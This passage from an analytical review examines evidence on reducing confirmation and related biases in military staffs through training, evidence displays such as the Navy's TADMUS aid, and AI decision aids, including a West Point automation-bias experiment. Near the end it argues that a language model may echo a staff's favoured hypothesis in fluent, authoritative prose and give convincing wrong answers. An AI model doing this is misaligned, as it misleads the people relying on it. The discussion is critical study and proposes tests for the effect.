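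The pattern does not always look like an error. In one of the three problems, the assessment was that the island's air defences would barely trouble American aircraft. The officers then learned that the enemy had shot down an advanced fighter despite its evasive manoeuvres, and that a second fighter was missing. Officers who had agreed with the assessment should have reconsidered, but those who had already strongly disagreed could not register stronger disagreement on the scale. On another problem, the general lowered his own rating.

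The problem about naval and air support gives the strongest evidence of overreaction. The new information was that the enemy was gathering ships and aircraft elsewhere in the region. The general still strongly agreed that the force on the island lacked support, while the controls wavered and the trained officers changed their views only about half as much. Even here, an officer could reasonably think that the nearby ships and aircraft might soon arrive.

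A fourth problem showed the opposite tendency. The first assessment was that the enemy was spread so thinly round the coast that American forces could easily stop it from reinforcing any one place. After learning that a company with six helicopters was probably waiting as a mobile reserve, some officers in the control group kept their first view, while trained officers were more willing to change theirs. Cohen and colleagues concluded that the course had taught officers to judge whether an explanation was plausible, without pushing them towards or away from their first assessment. That is the right aim for such a course, but each problem had too few controls to show that it succeeded.

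### Does it help more to watch or to practise?

The best evidence on how long the effects of training last comes from civilians. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) recruited people in Pittsburgh and randomly assigned them to a 30-minute video or a computer game of about an hour. The study had funding from the agency that funds research for the American intelligence services. The video explained three biases with acted examples and advice. In the game, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions that invited the same biases. After each level, they learned how biased their decisions had been and practised on new problems.

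One experiment covered confirmation bias and two other biases. A second covered three more, including projection, the assumption that other people think and feel as we do, which is close to mirror-imaging. The table gives the effect sizes. Each is the average improvement divided by how much the improvements varied.

| Bias and training | Straight after training | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias, game | 1.09 | 0.58 (8 weeks) |
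| Confirmation bias, video | 0.38 | 0.26 (8 weeks) |
| Projection, game | 1.11 | 0.54 (12 weeks) |
| Projection, video | 0.49 | 0.14 (12 weeks) |

If the improvements follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.09 means that about 86% of people improved, 0.58 means about 72%, and 0.26 about 60%. Half would improve by chance if the training did nothing. The game's effect on confirmation bias roughly halved in two months. If it kept halving at that rate, almost nothing would remain after a year, and many officers wait longer than that between a course and the job it prepares them for. Forgetting often slows over time, and two measurements are too few to show whether it did here, but nobody has published a test of this training after a year.

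Neither experiment had an untrained group, and people tend to do better the second time they meet a kind of puzzle, so practice may explain some of the gain. It probably does not explain all of it, because the game reduced confirmation bias more than the video did, both immediately and eight weeks later, and both groups had the same practice with the tests. The game taught three of the six forms of confirmation bias in the test. After eight weeks, players had kept more of their gain on the forms it had not taught (an effect of 0.65) than on those it had (0.24), although the difference disappeared after allowing for their starting scores. Morewedge and colleagues took the improvement on untaught forms as a sign that the training generalised, but familiarity with the test would also produce it.

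Straight after training, people who had watched the video scored 69 out of 100 on recognising and distinguishing biases, against 59 for those who had played the game. Yet the video watchers' own answers remained more biased than the game players'. A headquarters that lectures officers on bias and then tests whether they can define the terms may therefore not be measuring whether the lecture made them less biased.

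The six biases in these experiments did not include availability. Blunt and colleagues ran rapid-detection experiments with students, in which specialised training against seven errors gave individuals no advantage. So there is little reason yet to think that training stops a vivid ambush from raising an officer's estimate of the chance of another.

### Do professional analysts have anything left to gain?

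Training that helps the general public might do less for professional risk analysts. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, at a conference in a European country that they agreed not to name. The 71 analysts who took part had contributed to the country's assessment of dangers such as floods, pandemics and war. Of these, 56 completed both tests, which is between 50% and 60% of all such analysts in the country. The comparison group was 118 master's students in related subjects, of whom 116 completed both tests.

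The training lasted about 40 minutes. Participants heard a 15-minute lecture on biases and then worked together on a business case that exposes confirmation bias. Tests before and after the training asked them to choose ways of checking a hypothesis. In one kind of question, a cake made with margarine, honey and brown flour turns out well, and someone thinks the honey was the reason. Many people would keep the honey and change the other ingredients, but the better test is to replace only the honey. Similarly, if a convoy got through safely after changing its route, departure time and escort, a brigade would have to change back only the route to find out whether it mattered. Commanders would not want to run that test with real convoys.

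The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students, both on questions about national risks and on everyday ones. Both groups improved by about the same amount after training, but on average more than 35% of the analysts' answers and more than 45% of the students' answers were still biased.

Again there was no untrained group, and the second test came straight after the training. The gain could have come from practice, but not from an easier second set of questions, because half the participants took the two sets in the opposite order. The participants were civilians, and the analysts spent on average about a quarter of their working hours on risk analysis. Intelligence officers who read enemy reports all day might have less to learn, or their habits might be harder to change.

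Most participants thought they were less biased than the average person, but the strength of this belief was unrelated to how biased their answers were. A commander who offers a debiasing course to officers who feel they need it will therefore reach those who need it most only by chance.

### A test that nobody announced

People tested right after a lesson on bias know what the questions are about, unlike a staff officer reading a patrol report. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, came closer to the officer's situation with 290 graduate students at a business school in Paris. All but two of the students who were offered Morewedge's game volunteered to play it. Between six and 49 days after the game sessions began, the students had to solve a case in an ordinary class, and nobody told them that it was connected to the game.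 Some had already played and others had not.

In the case, each student ran a motor racing team and decided whether to race or withdraw. The story and the prize money favoured racing, but the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold weather that day. Students could discover this only by comparing a graph of the races in which engines had failed with a graph of the races in which they had not. The graph of failures alone seemed to show no pattern. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, and Heerma van Voss and colleagues also used it as a lesson.

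72.2% of untrained students chose to race, the inferior option, compared with 58.8% of trained students. Sellier and colleagues describe trained students as 29% less likely to choose it, but their percentages give a fall of about 19%, or 13 percentage points. That is still a useful effect from a single session, although most trained students chose wrongly.

Students picked their own session times, so the more careful ones might have signed up early. The effect remained after Sellier and colleagues controlled for grades and other differences. It also held among the 94 students who played within three days before or after the case. Among them, 48% of students who had played first chose to race, compared with 73% of those who had not yet played. However, trained students scored higher on a short test of whether people question an obvious answer, either because they were already more reflective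 or because the game had made them so.

The effect may have faded. Of the students who had played 11 days before the case, 57% chose to race, compared with 63% of those who had played at least 43 days before. That difference could easily be chance, but so could the nine-point gap between the 43-day group and the untrained students, because the 43-day group had only 57 people. The study is therefore better evidence that training transfers to a new problem within two weeks than that its effect lasts.

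### Better judgment or more caution?

Withdrawing was both the right answer in the racing case and the cautious one, so Sellier and colleagues considered whether the game had just made people more cautious. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, but the effect remained after controlling for confidence. This check is incomplete, because confidence in a choice is not the same as willingness to take risks. The written answers are a little more informative. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but not reliably more arguments against it. They may have put less effort into building a case for their first idea, or they may have written down whatever suited the choice they had already made.

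A test that uses only cases in which the first assessment is wrong can show the benefit of doubting that assessment, but not the harm of abandoning a right one. Suppose a staff must choose between two sectors and its first assessment is right 70% of the time. Untrained officers keep a right assessment 95% of the time and switch from a wrong one 30% of the time, so they end up right in 75.5% of cases. Trained officers switch from a wrong assessment 60% of the time but keep a right one only 80% of the time, so they end up right in 74% of cases. On a test using only wrong first assessments, trained officers would succeed twice as often as untrained ones, even though the training would make them slightly less accurate in the field.

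In Friedman's study, 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true. Nearly three-quarters of them were serving military officers, and the estimates were made between 2015 and 2023. Statements they rated 90% likely to be true were true about 58% of the time, and when they claimed to be completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

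At the start of the surveys, some officials, chosen at random, spent about two minutes reading an explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been. It said that nearly all of them would have scored better had they been less certain of every judgment. Friedman scored everyone by the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, so a lower score is better, and a person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.250.

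| Group | Average score | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Read the explanation (689 officials) | 0.274 | 23 points |
| Did not (643 officials) | 0.291 | 28 points |

This was a randomised test with a large sample, and the improvement is real. Officials becoming less certain accounted for 91% of it. The improvement closed about two-fifths of the gap to 0.250, the score for answering 50% to every question, so the average official who had read the explanation would still have done better by answering 50% every time.

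Lowering their certainty can improve officers' scores a lot, even if they learn nothing new about the world. For example, the statements that officials rated 90% likely were true 58% of the time. Leaving the ratings at 90% gives an average score of about 0.35, where lower is better. Reducing them to 80% gives 0.29, and reducing them to 58% gives 0.24. The same two minutes of training would have worsened the scores of the underconfident analysts whom Mandel and Barnes studied.

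Being less certain also does not remove a lean towards "yes". In another part of the study, half the officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. Across 280 such pairs, the two average answers added up to 110%, when they should come to no more than 100%. Friedman suggests that people may find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, which would be an effect of availability, or that they may simply tend to agree with what they read. A staff asked "Will they attack in the south?" may therefore give a higher probability than the same officers would imply if asked about the north. Putting one question to half the officers and the other question to the rest would show how large the lean is.

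### A rule in place of doubt

The British Army has tried a different approach, teaching junior officers to consider fewer factors. In *Training Fast and Frugal Heuristics in Military Decision Making*, Banks, Gamblin and Hutchinson (2020) first had six instructors at the Infantry Battle School read 32 versions of a task in which a platoon of a few dozen soldiers secures a road junction so that a convoy can pass. The versions varied 14 features, such as visibility and the number of gunmen. For each version, the instructors rated four options: attack, defend, withdraw or call for outside fire support.

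Three features predicted about 80% of the instructors' decisions: whether the platoon had a good approach to the junction, how strong the enemy was, and whether civilians were present. Banks and colleagues turned these into a simple decision rule. They then randomly assigned half of 58 officer cadets and junior officers, who had been in the Army for about 18 months on average, to two hours of training in the rule. The others used the standard analytical method they had already learned.

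Officers who had learned the rule matched the instructors' ratings about as closely as those using the standard method. They reported less mental demand, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049) and could be due to chance, since the study compared five workload measures. The groups did not differ on effort, time pressure or overall workload.

The test also favoured the rule, because the officers applied it to problems from the same 32 versions that Banks and colleagues had used to build it, and the right answers were the ratings it was designed to reproduce. Even so, the rule only matched the standard method. That may be good enough if the rule is easier to apply, but the test does not show how it would work at a junction unlike those in the exercise.

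The experiment did not measure bias. A fixed rule should prevent some kinds of bias, because the officer cannot give extra weight to the feature that came up in yesterday's ambush. But the rule cannot correct a biased reading of the features themselves. An officer who has explained away half the reports of gunmen will enter "weak enemy" and get the wrong answer even when applying the rule correctly. The rule also leaves out the other 11 features, so a report that would change an experienced officer's mind may not affect the result.

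### Would any of it survive a battle?

All of these tests took place in quiet settings. Morewedge's participants sat in private cubicles, the risk analysts in a seminar room and the British cadets in a classroom. Banks and colleagues reasonably suggest that a rule needing little mental effort would be most useful under stress, but they did not put anyone under stress. Cohen and colleagues warned that fading memory or the confusion of battle might undo their own training just when officers needed it.

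Lehner's teams drifted away from the procedures they had learned as time pressure increased, which is a reason to take that warning seriously. The crystal ball takes time, so an officer with ten minutes before a briefing can easily skip it. Cohen's underlying model includes a "quick test", under which an officer should question an assessment only if there is time, a mistake would have serious consequences, and the situation is unfamiliar. The 90-minute course left this test out, so the officers learned how to doubt an assessment without practising when to stop. Several told Cohen and colleagues that the part on handling surprises was too complex to apply after so little practice.

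The officers also worked alone, as did nearly everyone else in these studies, so it is unknown whether one trained officer would change a staff's estimate or be outvoted by untrained colleagues. Armies could find out by training a random half of the headquarters some months before a set of exercises and not mentioning bias on the day. The first reports should point to the enemy's real plan in some exercises and away from it in others. To show that training reduces bias, trained staffs would have to do better across both kinds of exercise combined, because a staff that had merely learned to distrust its first assessment would do worse when the first reports were right and better when they were misleading.

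## Do displays and computer aids, including AI, reduce bias?

Training helps only if officers remember it when the reports come in, but a display can change which evidence they notice without teaching them anything. For example, it can put a report that conflicts with their view in the middle of the screen, or show together two figures that they would otherwise have to keep in their heads. Padilla, Creem-Regehr and colleagues (2018) reviewed research on charts and maps in several fields and concluded that displays direct people's attention in ways that can both help and hinder decisions. The map of past bomb strikes that Williams blamed for narrow searches may have hindered decisions in this way.

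Evidence from officers is mixed. In Singapore, showing teams their members' plans shifted the teams' choices by less than one photograph in ten. Patriot officers who gave later cues more weight in a paper exercise tended to favour early cues at a simulator, perhaps because the screen gave them more information to explain away the later ones.

### Laying the evidence out in a line

In 2008 Maia Cook and Harvey Smallman tested a display on 27 naval trainee analysts and reservists. Each intelligence problem had a hypothesis and eight items of evidence, rated from 1 (least supportive) to 7 (most supportive). The analysts chose the four they thought most useful for judging the hypothesis and ranked them. The problems contained equal amounts of supporting and conflicting evidence, so an analyst who mostly chose items rated above 4 was favouring the hypothesis.

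The analysts saw the evidence either as text or spread along a horizontal line according to its rating. They favoured supporting items in both formats, but the line display made their choices significantly more balanced. Showing them other analysts' ratings did not have this effect. They also tended to rank the most supportive items as the most important.

The line probably helps because four choices bunched at one end are easy to see, whereas someone reading a list has to keep count. Like any table of evidence, it cannot help an officer who has misread a report.

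In *A Crowdsourced Study of Visual Strategies for Mitigating Confirmation Bias* (2022), Chuanromanee and Metoyer adapted the task for 540 college graduates recruited online. Each participant played an editor judging a book proposal and received the hypothesis that it was either strong or weak. The score is the average rating of the evidence the participant chose, weighted by the participant's ranking, and 4 is neutral.

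| Format | Average score | p-value against text only |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 4.90 | |
| Contrary evidence highlighted | 4.54 | 0.01 |
| Slider showing which way the chosen items leaned | 4.66 | 0.11 |
| Radar chart | 4.74 | 0.28 |
| Colour for every rating | 4.77 | 0.39 |
| Small bar beside each item | 5.04 | 0.35 |

Highlighting the contrary evidence was the only format that made a significant difference. With five comparisons, there was about a 5% chance of at least one p-value this low even if no format worked. None of the five formats copied Cook and Smallman's line, so the weak results for the other four don't contradict their findings.

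A score above 4 also does not necessarily indicate bias, because strong evidence is useful whichever way it points. In the set supplied with the "strong proposal" hypothesis, the four items furthest from neutral average 4.3. The strongest item supports the hypothesis, so an unbiased person who ranked it first would score higher still. This affects all the formats equally, so the comparison between them is still valid.

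Highlighting contrary reports would be easy to add to a headquarters log, but somebody would first have to record which assessment the staff favour and which reports count against it. The highlighting would also draw attention only to evidence against that assessment, even when the assessment was right, and neither experiment tested whether this leads people to give up good assessments.

### What the US Navy built after the Vincennes

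The crew of the USS Vincennes could read the airliner's current altitude, but they had to remember an earlier figure to tell that it was climbing. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, fault the display for not showing past altitudes. They also cite a 1995 account in which five people at separate displays reported the aircraft as descending. That makes one petty officer's slip a less complete explanation, although people in the same room may have repeated one another.

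The Navy's research programme on tactical decisions under stress began in response to this disaster and to the 1987 attack on the USS Stark, whose captain had judged an approaching aircraft harmless. Because the two captains made opposite errors, an aid that only made crews slower to fire might have saved the airliner but would not have helped the Stark.

Hutchins and colleagues first tested officers without an aid. Six pairs, each a commanding officer and a tactical action officer (who directs the fighting for the commanding officer), worked through four simulated scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 important contacts in each. The researchers counted an average of 14 errors serious enough to risk lives or political embarrassment. The pairs took only half of the actions their rules of engagement required.

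Most of these errors were failures to act, which the researchers traced largely to overloaded memory and attention. Officers forgot whether they had warned an aircraft, or confused one track with another. Some errors looked like belief persistence, as when officers kept their first view of a threat throughout a scenario regardless of new information. The researchers also classed it as confirmation bias when officers judged an aircraft by old intelligence or by similar aircraft. That label is doubtful, because such information can be a good guide to what is likely.

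The aid they built gave officers the ship's existing data in a different form. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, describe several parts:

- A graph plotted each aircraft's height against its distance from the ship, with its past path and the range of its weapons.
- Another panel showed which actions the crew had taken and which were due.
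- A panel called "basis for assessment" listed the evidence for and against the current view of an aircraft, along with the assumptions behind that view.

The third panel was the one meant to reduce confirmation bias. To call an aircraft a threat, for example, an officer might have to assume that it was carrying a weapon. Seeing this assumption written down could prompt the officer to send a friendly aircraft to check.

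Eight expert teams tested an early version, each doing two scenarios with the aid and two without, in a varied order. With the aid, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts at the early and middle checks, but not at the late one, when the threats may have been obvious anyway. They were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats. They did not warn more aircraft or point fire-control radar at more of them, which suggests that the aid had not simply made them more aggressive. They also spent less time asking one another for basic data.

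These are good results for working officers on a realistic task, but they do not measure bias, because counts of contacts, actions and messages cannot show whether an officer gave contrary evidence more weight. The researchers also could not test the panels separately. The officers mostly used the panels that offered a quick summary, and they rated the "basis for assessment" panel as helpful mainly when the data conflicted and they had time. The improvement could therefore have come entirely from giving them less to remember.

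Even without removing anyone's bias, a display of past altitudes might have corrected the false report on the Vincennes. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998) wrote in *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays* that much work remained on how to design such systems and train people to use them. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith set out a plan to combine the aid with training in the programme's last phase.

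### New hypotheses or the staff's own assumption?

The Navy's aid mostly rearranged data. AI aids can also identify targets, summarise reports and propose courses of action. American forces use one called the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data to help find targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an Army corps used it to match, with 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. A smaller cell is cheaper and faster, but it has fewer people who might notice a mistake. If a database still lists a school as a naval facility, as reportedly happened before the Minab strike, a faster aid will pass on the error sooner.

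An AI aid could reduce bias by suggesting hypotheses that the staff had not considered, since an incomplete list can cause overconfidence. A language model can suggest ten more hypotheses in seconds, but this helps only if some are plausible and the staff take them seriously. A model trained on the same manuals as the officers may omit the same possibilities.

An aid could also increase bias by repeating the staff's own assumption in a more authoritative form. Suppose a staff that is 70% sure of a southern attack asks a language model to summarise the evidence for one. The model produces a fluent page based on the staff's own reports. If the officers treat it as a colleague's independent opinion, with a likelihood ratio of 3, their confidence rises to 88%. But the model would have written much the same page if the enemy were going north, so the page should barely change their confidence.

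The wording of a question affects how much staff can learn from an aid's answer. Suppose they are 70% confident of a southern attack, and their wording leads the aid to answer "south" 90% of the time if the attack is southern and 80% of the time if it is northern. An answer of "south" should then raise their confidence only to 72%, while "north" should lower it to 54%.

So far this is an argument rather than a finding, though experiments with people other than military staffs support some of its premises. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people gave more weight to sources that seemed authoritative and rated statements as truer after seeing them repeatedly. It also notes that language models often give wrong but convincing answers. An aid that repeats the staff's assumption in confident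 prose would combine apparent authority, repetition and a convincing but possibly wrong answer.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias means deferring too readily to a machine, either by following its wrong advice or by failing to act because it gave no alert. Algorithm aversion means discounting a machine's advice despite good reason to rely on it.

Some scholars fear that AI aids will lead officers to accept a machine's output passively. Kahn and colleagues reply that the fault would lie with the people using the aid, or with procedures that require them to follow it without thinking. They also cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of over-reliance with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

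A more accurate aid can be worth having even if officers catch a smaller share of its errors. If an aid is wrong 10% of the time and officers catch half of its errors, 5 errors in every 100 answers get through. If a better aid is wrong 2% of the time and officers catch a tenth of its errors, 1.8 get through. But if an enemy learned how to fool the better aid, officers would catch few of the resulting errors.

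Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, because the ship's system had correctly identified the airliner and the crew overrode it. The case fits only partly, because the military code and the false report of a descent also misled the crew.

### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 the same team tested 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

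Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some features partly or fully hidden. They gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, described as extensively tested or as still in testing. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right.

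The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when its advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

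On both measures, the cadets followed the AI into error less than half as often as the public, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public clearly tended to agree.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, though they acknowledge that the experiment cannot prove it. The cadets' skill at the task could also explain it. The public scored 52% in practice, about what guessing would give. If an adviser is right 70% of the time, someone whose own answer has a 52% chance of being right should switch when the adviser disagrees, because their answer then has only a 32% chance. Someone with a 77% chance should keep their answer, which still has a 59% chance. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure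 of skill. Attitudes to AI may also have changed between 2022 and 2025.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row of the table as algorithm aversion, and conclude that it was equally common in both groups and much more common than automation bias. The counts don't support this. The AI should have been right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and the researchers recorded rejections of correct advice in 229 of them, or 89%. If these were all real rejections, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in at least 89% of those rounds, but they were right 77% of the time in practice. The figure must therefore include many rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

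The cadets' answers depended more on how well tested the adviser was said to be than on whether it was an AI or a human. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested, against 4.6% otherwise, while the difference between AI and human advice was too small to be reliable. The public showed no reliable difference on either count. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as good calibration, and outside the laboratory it would usually be sensible to trust a tested system more. In this experiment, however, the "well-tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other, so the cadets deferred more because of a label that did not reflect accuracy.

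### What nobody has measured yet

The West Point experiment did not test for confirmation bias. The cadets' first answers came from a glance at a picture, and the AI's advice did not depend on those answers. A staff officer who asks a language model about the enemy's plan has usually held a view for hours, and can reveal it in the question. The experiment also measured only one form of automation bias, and did not test whether people miss threats because an aid stays silent.

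No study published in 2026 seems to have given military staffs a language model as an assistant and measured the effect on their confirmation bias. A direct test would give every staff the same reports and let some staffs use a model. Half of the staffs with a model would tell it their favoured hypothesis before asking for an assessment, and the other half would ask for the assessment first. If the model repeats the assumptions it is given, the staffs that stated their hypothesis first should end up more confident than the reports justify.

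A staff can run a simple version of this check on its own aid. In separate sessions, one officer asks the aid for evidence that the attack will come in the south, and another asks for evidence that it will come in the north. If the two answers are equally persuasive, neither is a reason to change the estimate.
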